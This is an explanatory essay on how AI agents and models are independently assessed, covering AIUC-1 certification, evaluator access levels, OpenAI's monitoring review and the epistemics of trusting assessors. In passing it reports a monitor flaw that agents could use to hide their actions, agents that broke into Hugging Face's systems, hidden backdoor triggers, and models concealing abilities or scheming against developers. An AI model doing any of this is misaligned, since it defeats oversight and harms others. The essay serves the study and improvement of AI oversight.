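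In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which is responsible for SOC 2, and AIUC launched an offering for AI agents that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). For the returns vendor, SOC 2 would cover the staff who can change the refund limit, and AIUC-1 would cover customers who try to get around it.

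The combination may also lend AIUC-1 some of the accounting profession's authority, but evidence about staff access doesn't make AIUC's tests more independent. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's own credibility. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon, since the AICPA has opened a consultation on them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

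### One company with several jobs

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps vendors prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, whose criticism Zeltser summarises, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A demanding standard might drive away paying vendors. An auditor who thinks AIUC's tests missed something would have to contradict the company that approves auditors. AIUC also tests safeguards that it helped the vendor fix.

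An AIUC-1 auditor may not also help its client prepare for the audit, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS Marketplace, where Amazon's cloud customers can buy other companies' software and services. AIUC itself does both the preparation and the testing. It could remove this conflict of interest fairly easily by leaving the preparation to consultants.

These conflicts don't show that AIUC has passed any unsound agents, and AIUC is subject to some checks. It publishes the standard and a log of changes, so outsiders would notice if it dropped a requirement. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies helps shape the standard, and companies that buy agents have good reason to want it strict. But some members have other interests. KPMG joined the consortium when it obtained its own certificate, and AIUC spoke of a "broader assurance relationship" with it. Fieldguide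 is a certified vendor whose software auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits.

arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a guide to software quality, describes the standard as the commercial initiative of one small company. That has advantages in a new field. AIUC can revise its requirements every quarter as attackers find new methods, and Dattani said in an announcement by Schellman (2026) that pairing the firm's audits with AIUC's tests makes certification faster. A committee of many organisations might still be arguing over its first draft.

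It also means many agents depend on the same tests. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assessments and warned that relying on a few assessors or methods can cause "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC-1. If AIUC's scenarios overlook a kind of attack, every certified agent may be vulnerable to it, and a vendor can't reduce that risk by hiring a different audit firm.

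### Whether AIUC would lose money

AIUC answers its critics by saying that its insurance business would pay for its mistakes. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". An insurer also sees which failures lead to claims and can add them to its tests, unlike an auditor who never hears from the client's customers.

The argument has support from outside the company. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own safety auditors, because insurers would risk their own capital on their judgements. Shipping shows how powerful insurance can be when a business can't operate without it. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, nearly all major oil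 ports require tankers to have liability cover, so Iran's oil exports fell sharply when ships carrying its oil could not get it.

But none of AIUC-1's 51 requirements obliges a vendor to buy insurance. If a certified vendor doesn't buy any from AIUC, AIUC has no claims to pay when the agent fails, though it still risks its reputation, as any certifier does.

When a vendor does buy a policy, the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear. Its first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back this policy, so they may bear much of any loss.

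Suppose AIUC makes £60,000 a year from certifying and insuring the returns vendor, and an unsound agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a £1 million insured loss in that year. If AIUC bore the whole loss, passing the agent would cost it £100,000 on average, so it would do better to refuse. Refusing would be the better choice only if AIUC bore more than 60 per cent of the loss. If other insurers bore 90 per cent, AIUC's average cost would be £10,000 and passing the agent would be profitable. The other insurers would then have the stronger reason to care about the tests, and they could insist on seeing the results or stop backing the policies.

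This example assumes a fixed premium, but an insurer can profit from a bad agent by charging more. If the agent adds £100,000 to expected claims and the premium can rise by £120,000, AIUC has no financial reason to turn the vendor away. Insurance rewards AIUC for estimating the risk correctly, not for refusing to certify risky agents. Two agents could have the same certificate while one vendor pays three times as much for the same cover, so a shop would learn more from the premiums than from the certificates.

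AIUC also pays nothing for harm that its policies don't cover. The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (facts the AI invents). AIUC-1 has requirements on much else, including bias, offensive replies and help with making weapons. Many victims never claim even when a policy covers the harm. A customer wrongly refused £20 will probably give up. CSIS describes insurers retreating from AI more widely, which would leave more kinds of harm that nobody pays to prevent.

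Rare harms are a problem even if AIUC bears the whole loss. Suppose it has certified ten unsound agents, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a large loss. There is a 55 per cent chance that none of them will cause one in three years, and AIUC might take the absence of losses as a sign that its tests work. The interview notes for Zeno.FM list "synthetic loss data" (simulated claims) among the topics, presumably because real claims are still scarce. Slow harms similarly weaken the incentive, since the loss may come after the policy has ended or after AIUC has collected years of fees.

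A fault in a widely used model could cause the opposite problem by setting off many claims at once. AIUC had raised $15 million by February 2026, according to TBPN Digest. A company can't lose more than it has, so losses far beyond its capital give it little extra reason to be careful. AIUC's reply is strongest for errors such as wrong refunds, because shops can price them and claim within months, provided that AIUC bears most of the cost.

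### When the agent changes

An accurate certificate can be out of date a week after AIUC issues it. AIUC-1 requires vendors to define which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a material change to the main instructions, or adding or removing safeguards. Vendors must also name an approver for each kind of change and test the new version before release. These steps are internal, so the vendor decides what counts as an important change, as Boeing did with MCAS.

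The standard's examples include a 10 per cent change in test performance, which would be too coarse for the returns agent. If its share of correct refunds fell from 99 to 95 per cent, the change would be well under 10 per cent, but a retailer with 100,000 returns a year would go from 1,000 wrong refunds to 5,000.

AIUC's quarterly tests should catch some of the changes that the vendor misjudges, but only after their release. A vendor that updates its agent every two weeks will release about six versions between tests. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

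AIUC's advice to banks is more demanding than these requirements. It defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a safeguard or an earlier conclusion about the system. Such a change should lead to a new assessment of whatever it affects. For the returns agent, this might mean:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | All results on the agent's behaviour | All behavioural tests, but not the audit of data storage |
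| A new instruction to offer vouchers before refunds | Results on refund decisions and truthfulness | Ordinary and hostile refund cases |
| A new tool that reads customers' emails | Results on hidden commands and data leaks | Attacks through emails, and the agent's access to data |
| A refund limit of £300 instead of £100 | The conclusion that possible losses are acceptable | The new limit, and whether to allow it at all |
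| A newly discovered attack, with no change to the agent | Results on resistance to attacks | The new attack and variations on it |

Reassessing only the affected parts saves time, but AIUC recommends it only where the assessor can show which parts a change does not affect. This is difficult with a language model, because an instruction to sound friendlier could also make the agent more likely to grant refunds it should refuse. It is much easier for safeguards outside the model. If the payment system rejects any refund above £100, that limit should still work after the vendor replaces the model.

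The vendor may not know about a change either, for instance when the company that hosts the model replaces it with a compressed version. Running a few hundred fixed cases every day would reveal a large drop in performance, though probably not a small one. An expiry date limits how long unnoticed changes can build up, but 12 months is a long time for an agent whose vendor updates it every two weeks. The registry could help by showing the date of the last test and the version that AIUC tested. Until it does, a shop can require the vendor by contract to give notice before changing the model, the tools or the refund limit.

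## Access, time and freedom to publish

An assessor with no financial ties to the vendor can still miss a serious fault, or find one and be unable to tell anyone. The outside evaluator that tested the returns agent could only send it messages as a customer would, had two weeks for the work, and could publish its results only if its contract with the vendor allowed it. These limits would have been the same if a charity had paid for the evaluation.

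### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an assessor can find out depends partly on its access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the assessor sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, but sees none of its internal calculations. Grey-box access adds a limited view of those calculations, such as the probability the model gave to each word. It also lets the assessor fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the assessor's own examples. With white-box access, the assessor can read and change all the model's internal signals.

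Black-box testing can miss a dangerous fault because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. Suppose somebody has tampered with the returns agent's model so that it approves any refund when a message contains a certain phrase. If one test message in a million would contain that phrase, an evaluator who sends 50,000 messages has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research in which black-box methods proved unreliable at finding such hidden triggers, known as backdoors.

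An assessor may also mistake a refusal for an inability. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to do so, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Developers can reduce this risk without revealing the model's internals by giving the assessor a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or by switching off the filters that screen requests and replies. One assessor with black-box access may therefore learn much more than another.

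Grey-box access lets an evaluator measure rare behaviour with fewer runs. If the returns agent wrongly approves a particular complaint once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the agent replies with a single word, "approve" or "refuse", an evaluator who can see the probability of each word can read the probability of a wrong approval from a single run. This works less well when an agent reasons at length before deciding, because its reasoning differs from run to run and the probability of the final word changes with it.

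Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model hides or refuses to use. But it may teach the model something new, and then the assessor will overestimate what the released version can do. That matters less if customers can fine-tune the model too, since they could teach it the same thing.

White-box methods can uncover dangerous abilities that don't show up in a model's answers to requests, and Charnock and colleagues expect these methods to give the most accurate results. An assessor might look for internal signals associated with lying, or alter some signals and see whether a hidden behaviour appears. The assessor can still misread a signal, because one that seems to mark lying may really mark fiction. Even a perfect understanding of the model wouldn't reveal a fault in the payment software that a vendor had connected to it.

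An assessor also needs information about the product. Without seeing an agent's instructions, an assessor may not realise that the agent failed a task only because those instructions forbade it. If the returns vendor's engineers had already seen the agent obey hidden orders in delivery notes, telling the evaluator would have saved it several days.

Developers sometimes give a yes-or-no statement instead of documents. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR couldn't check this, so the statement was weaker evidence than the results themselves. It was still some evidence, because a company takes a bigger risk by making a specific false statement than by keeping quiet. Charnock and colleagues class such statements as minimal disclosure and put access to full internal reports and test records at the other end of their scale.

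### Four days with Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment and received only four days, according to a SecureBio disclosure that NPR describes. In the disclosure, SecureBio compares this with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

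Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

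With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses using tests they already have, but they seldom have time to design new tests or build the software an agent needs to do its best. A bug in the evaluator's software can make a capable agent look helpless, and an evaluator who finds the bug at the end may not have time to repeat the test. A short evaluation is therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one.

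Developers have reasons to keep tests short. Their staff have to supervise the evaluators, and a month of testing can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test something different from what customers get. An evaluator could start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. Four days might have been enough for those repeats, but SecureBio had only four days for all its testing.

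Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses to do its work in four days may not get access at all.

### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" and lists questions about the test conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

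SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety training or filters. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it must say so in its public report. It accepts no funding that depends on the results and discloses any funding it does accept. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

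Some of SecureBio's rules go beyond AEF-1. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do better on the tasks it has shared. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody can quote its findings out of context.

The word "sufficient" is an obvious weakness in the standard. Charnock and colleagues criticize AEF-1 for not specifying when an evaluator needs each kind of access. One evaluator might consider black-box access sufficient for a biology test, while another might insist on fine-tuning the model. AEF-1 also describes the 20 days only as often necessary, not as a strict minimum.

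But the standard does make poor terms visible. Without the disclosure, a reader might have mistaken SecureBio's findings on Astra for the result of a full evaluation. OpenAI also has to consider newspapers repeating that the evaluators had four days, and that publicity may do more than a private complaint to get them longer next time.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, each had a researcher working inside OpenAI to test the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

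METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their findings apply only to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The visit lasted at most 16 working days, which is four times as long as SecureBio had but still short of 20.

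OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it.

The two organisations also investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and the researchers had planned a two-day visit, but the investigation took six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. If the researchers had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

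Six days was also too short for people to read everything, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this as evidence that the investigation was incomplete. That is correct, but we know it partly because the researchers disclosed it.

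### What OpenAI agreed to in November

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors access similar to an employee's. The agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire give them much less access than that.

Apollo has the longest engagement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. According to thezvi, they can study unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of behaviour that monitors flagged. But OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to.

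This last condition could matter a great deal. Suppose three of a company's 20 safety engineers know about a fault and would admit it if an assessor asked. An assessor who interviews five of the 20 at random has a 60 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the five, the chance could be zero, even if the company isn't trying to hide the fault. It may pick people who are good at explaining things and have time to spare.

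Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if its subject has the final say on so much of it. All three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short, noting that assessors get no access to the company's internal chat. But he thinks the investigations are valuable and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Both judgements can be right, because Apollo will probably learn more in four months than any outsider could through a customer's interface, even if OpenAI chooses every interviewee.

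### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 offer a way to compare such arrangements. They indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the audited company is. A company that does badly in a level 3 audit may be much less safe than one that does well in a level 1 audit.

| Level | How the auditor works | What can still escape it | State in January 2026 |
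|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides | Risks elsewhere in the company, and false or missing information | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Planned concealment | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
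| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers all relevant systems, processes and risks | Some deception by a determined company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Small deceptions, and dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for every developer of frontier AI. They called for research and early trials for the two highest levels, since neither the technology nor the organisations for such audits existed yet.

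By the end of 2026 the deepest assessments had some features of AAL-2. METR and Redwood read OpenAI's code instead of relying on a description of it, and Apollo can run its own tests on unreleased models. But AAL-2 also requires a view of the whole company, and each of these assessments covers one part of it. According to thezvi, none of the four agreements lets an assessor check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Narrow assessments could eventually add up to broad coverage, if somebody makes sure the worst problems don't fall in the gaps between them.

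AAL-4 is much further away. An auditor who has to rule out deception can't let the company choose the interviewees or decide which records exist. The auditor would need ways to confirm, for instance, that the company hadn't trained another model elsewhere.

Because an audit finding can go out of date within days, Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They propose occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, along with automatic monitoring of settings that change every week.

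Several of the scale's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, and would benefit if companies adopted it. AVERI, the institute Brundage co-founded to promote such audits, has received money from AIUC, as The Decoder reports, and from employees of leading AI companies. These interests are a reason to look for other evidence before accepting that companies should pay for the higher levels, though they don't make the levels less useful as a description.

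### Who decides what the public reads

An assessor that finds a fault may still need the developer's permission to publish it. Some contracts between AI companies and their evaluators forbid the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters, which saw one of them. Technology companies commonly require this of firms they work with. These clauses are meant to protect secrets, but a company could also use them to suppress bad results if it decides what is confidential. The returns vendor, for example, could then classify the six failed hostile cases as secret because they reveal how its filters work.

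In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

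Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models work. This is odd, because a report by a new firm with no reputation for candour most needs to be free of the company's influence. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

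Redactions do much less damage if the assessor can explain how they affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. An assessor free to make this statement will normally make it whenever it is true, so its absence is a reason for suspicion.

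The terms for the monitoring review were worse. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. METR and Redwood could not disclose those redactions independently, though they had done so in some earlier evaluations. Readers knew that findings were missing but had little means of judging how much they mattered.

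Apollo's agreement is better in this respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and works well for facts that leave a trace, such as a skipped test, but it works badly for complaints about pressure from managers, which may exist only in what people say.

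Transluce's first assessment, a six-week project, has a stricter limit. thezvi reports that Transluce can't share results about models OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public has the fewest other ways to learn about.

Even an assessor with wide freedom to publish may hold back. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. That concern is reasonable, and no clause on editorial control would remove it.

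### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors inside a company depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to their dealings with outside assessors.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him verbally that he was fired over how he communicated with METR, and had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took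 this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Its security staff examined their phones and saw that some had set their messages to the researcher to disappear.

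The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Leakers use disappearing messages, but so do many people with nothing to hide, and the setting would also have erased anything that could have cleared the researchers. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief mainly reflects OpenAI's reputation, since they had not seen the messages either.

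The effect on assessments depends only partly on who is right. An employee who saw colleagues lose their jobs after talking to METR, without knowing exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to tell assessors less. The researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's leaders. They also feared that the company would use the affair to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was among the four assessors OpenAI signed up in November. A written rule on what employees may tell assessors would protect honest staff and make real leaks easier to prove.

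### Secrets, security and the researchers' letter

In their letter of September 2026, which more than 200 people had signed by October, the researchers asked for most of what these assessors lacked. They called for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same level of access as a company's own safety employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters.

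Access at that level would let assessors discover things they didn't know to ask for. If they had to request each document by name, they would rarely request the embarrassing ones. METR's version is a little narrower and probably easier for a company to accept. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, it asks for roughly the access that an employee studying similar questions would have. Under that rule, an assessor of OpenAI's monitoring system could read all its code but not open the customer accounts.

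Companies have serious reasons to hesitate before granting access. Grey-box access can reveal trade secrets even if the assessor never sees the model itself. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities it returned. A malicious user could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass information between them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which presents the developers' view, therefore recommends third-party assessments only "where appropriate" and calls for them to be secure as well as rigorous.

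Charnock and colleagues think leaks by assessors are unlikely and that known methods can probably control the risk. An assessor can work through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or in a supervised room with an account that expires. Other industries use such methods routinely, and companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a financial auditor seldom learns something that a rival could use to build a better product the following month.

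Some protections barely affect the assessment. METR and Redwood could presumably have reached the same conclusions whether or not their laptops left the building. Other protections limit the assessment more. An observer from the company can prevent leaks, but employees may speak less freely in front of one. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed preventing an evaluator who works inside one developer from working at another at the same time. If METR had to keep a separate team of five at each of the six companies in the White House Accord, it would need 30 of its fewer than 50 staff to do so.

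The letter and the companies disagree less about publication than they seem to. An assessor can have full editorial control without publishing trade secrets. Under SecureBio's rules, the developer can protect confidential information and SecureBio still controls its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's directors and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then see whether the redactions were honest. A company still has to accept the risk that an assessor will misjudge what a rival could infer from a harmless-looking sentence, but that risk seems modest compared with the benefit of a report that people have reason to believe.

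The hardest cases are those where the information a company keeps secret is also the source of the danger. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access, including office space and internal tools, but excluded some subjects, among them the architecture of its models, because of the damage a leak could do. The researchers dismissed from OpenAI had been warning about architecture in particular, because they feared that new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An assessor who doesn't know the design can still test whether a finished model's written reasoning matches what it does, but can't warn anyone in advance that the next model may not produce reasoning a person can read.

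## The regress problem and results that outsiders can verify

Suppose an assessor gets everything the researchers' letter asked for, including full access and control of its own report. A shop that reads the report still has to take the assessor's word for what it found. If the assessor points to its accreditation, the shop can ask why it should believe the accreditor, and so on. As an argument, the worry runs like this:

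1. Nobody has good reason to trust an AI agent without a trustworthy assessment of it.
2. Nobody has good reason to trust an assessment unless something else vouches for it.
3. Whatever vouches for it needs something to vouch for it in turn.
4. A chain of vouching that never ends, or that runs in a circle, gives nobody a good reason for anything.
5. So nobody has good reason to trust an AI agent.

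The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds the problem as far back as Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The first premise is true only if a shop's own trial of an agent counts as an assessment. A bigger problem is that "vouches" is ambiguous. If only another organisation can vouch for an assessor, the second premise is false, because a shop can check for itself whether a customer who was owed £40 got £40. When an assessor keeps predicting such results correctly, the shop has a reason to believe the assessor that did not come from another organisation. If any evidence counts as vouching, the second premise is plausible but the third is not, because a shopkeeper can reasonably rely on a bank statement that nobody has certified.

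A sceptic's doubt about bank statements gives no particular reason to distrust assessments of AI agents, because the same doubt applies equally to wages, rent and prices.

The argument therefore doesn't prove that trust has no foundation, though it describes quite well what happens when each assessor examines only the paperwork of the assessor below.

### Checks on paperwork

Auditing had spread through Britain's companies, hospitals and universities by 1997, when the British accounting scholar Michael Power published *The Audit Society*. Power argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's own systems of control instead of its work, partly because those systems leave records they can inspect. Such an audit can reassure people while revealing little about whether patients recover or students learn.

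The returns vendor could end up in the same position. It records its tests before each update, an auditor confirms that the records exist, a certifier reads the audit, and an accreditor inspects the certifier's files. They may all do their jobs honestly, but none of the outsiders has watched the agent pay a refund. Adding another body to read the accreditor's files would reassure people but tell them very little more about the agent.

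Power's book describes a tendency and doesn't measure how often audits fail. Checking controls can also be worthwhile in itself, since a vendor that has to show its test records will probably test more. In Gujarat, a check on the auditors helped a great deal, but the engineering colleges that did it measured the pollution at the same plants again rather than rereading the auditors' files. Their readings could therefore be usefully compared with the auditors' without a third body to certify the colleges.

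### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman asks how someone who doesn't understand a field can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, all of which a shop could use on assessors:

| Evidence | What a shop could look at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether each assessor can answer the other's objections | A fluent speaker may seem better informed |
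| Agreement from other experts | Whether other assessors find the same | They may all rely on one source |
| Ratings and credentials | Accreditation and references | They rest on the opinions of yet more experts |
| Interests and biases | Who pays, and what else they buy | A whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | How earlier findings turned out | The outcome may come too late to help |

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. He argues that laypeople can check an expert's answers to some questions even if they couldn't have answered them, because a question can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and easy at another. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, especially questions with thousands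 of possible answers, is unlikely to be guessing.

An assessor can invite this kind of check by predicting, for instance, that an agent will get fewer than 2 per cent of refunds wrong in the next six months. Even a small number of outcomes can be informative. In the earlier example, about 96 per cent of the agents that the strict assessor passed were sound, compared with 70 per cent for the lax one. The strict assessor is therefore about 55 times as likely as the lax one to produce a record of 19 sound agents out of 20, but only about six times as likely to produce a record of 18.

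Track records can also support the credentials that seemed to start the regress. Goldman argues that if some assessors have proved themselves by their predictions, it is reasonable to give weight to their opinions of other assessors and to the people they train. A certificate can then be good evidence even if it is several steps removed from a track record, as long as the chain of training and endorsement leads back to outcomes that somebody has checked.

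Goldman admits that laypeople seldom have access to an expert's track record. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's past mistakes. A shop may never notice that its AI agent gave refunds that were too large, and the vendor may replace the model before the six months are up. An assessor might also build an impressive record by making only easy predictions. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is unacceptable to wait and see whether the assessor was right.

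### Assessors who want different results

A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the analyses with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. But a reader who knows who funded an analysis can at least allow for possible bias.

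A reader can learn more from two assessors if their interests conflict. Suppose the returns vendor's tester reports that 2 per cent of refunds are wrong and a rival vendor's tester reports 5 per cent. If each tester is biased only in favour of their own employer, the true figure is probably somewhere between, and the shop can infer this without anyone vouching for either tester. If the rival's tester looks hard for faults and also finds 2 per cent, that is much better evidence than another report from a tester friendly to the vendor.

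Something like this happened in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, including faults. Their interests were not completely opposed, though. Neither company gains from making the public afraid of AI in general, and a company that judges the other harshly may expect the same treatment the next time.

### A second assessor with the same blind spot

If one report isn't convincing, asking for another may not help. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers who agree with him add no evidence beyond his word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is.

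The returns agents make the point in numbers. Of 1,000 agents, 700 are sound. An assessor passes 95 per cent of the sound ones, which is 665, and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, which is 60, so an agent with its certificate has a 92 per cent chance of being sound. Now a second assessor examines the agents that passed, and also approves 95 per cent of the sound ones. Call the share of the 60 unsound agents that it approves *q*. Then:

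$$\text{odds that the agent is sound}=\underbrace{\frac{700}{300}}_{\text{the market}}\times\underbrace{\frac{0.95}{0.20}}_{\text{one pass}}\times\underbrace{\frac{0.95}{q}}_{\text{another pass}}$$

| Second assessor | Unsound agents, out of 60, that it also passes | Chance that an agent with two passes is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strict, with independent errors | 12 | 98% |
| Twice as lax, with independent errors | 24 | 96% |
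| Equally strict, with mostly the same errors | 48 | 93% |
| Equally strict, with almost entirely the same errors | 57 | 92% |

In the bottom row, *q* is 0.95 and the last fraction equals one. The second assessor is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, so its certificate adds no information for anyone who has already seen the first one. This is true even though the second assessor doesn't simply copy the first, and rejects some agents that the first passed. A lax assessor that makes different mistakes from the first is more useful than a strict one that makes the same mistakes.

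In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that unoriginal opinions are always worthless, and Goldman's rule looks too strong if the follower has chosen carefully. Suppose a firm has watched several assessors for years and copies only the one whose findings held up. A shop can then learn something about that assessor from the firm's agreement. In the formula, *q* would be somewhat below 0.95.

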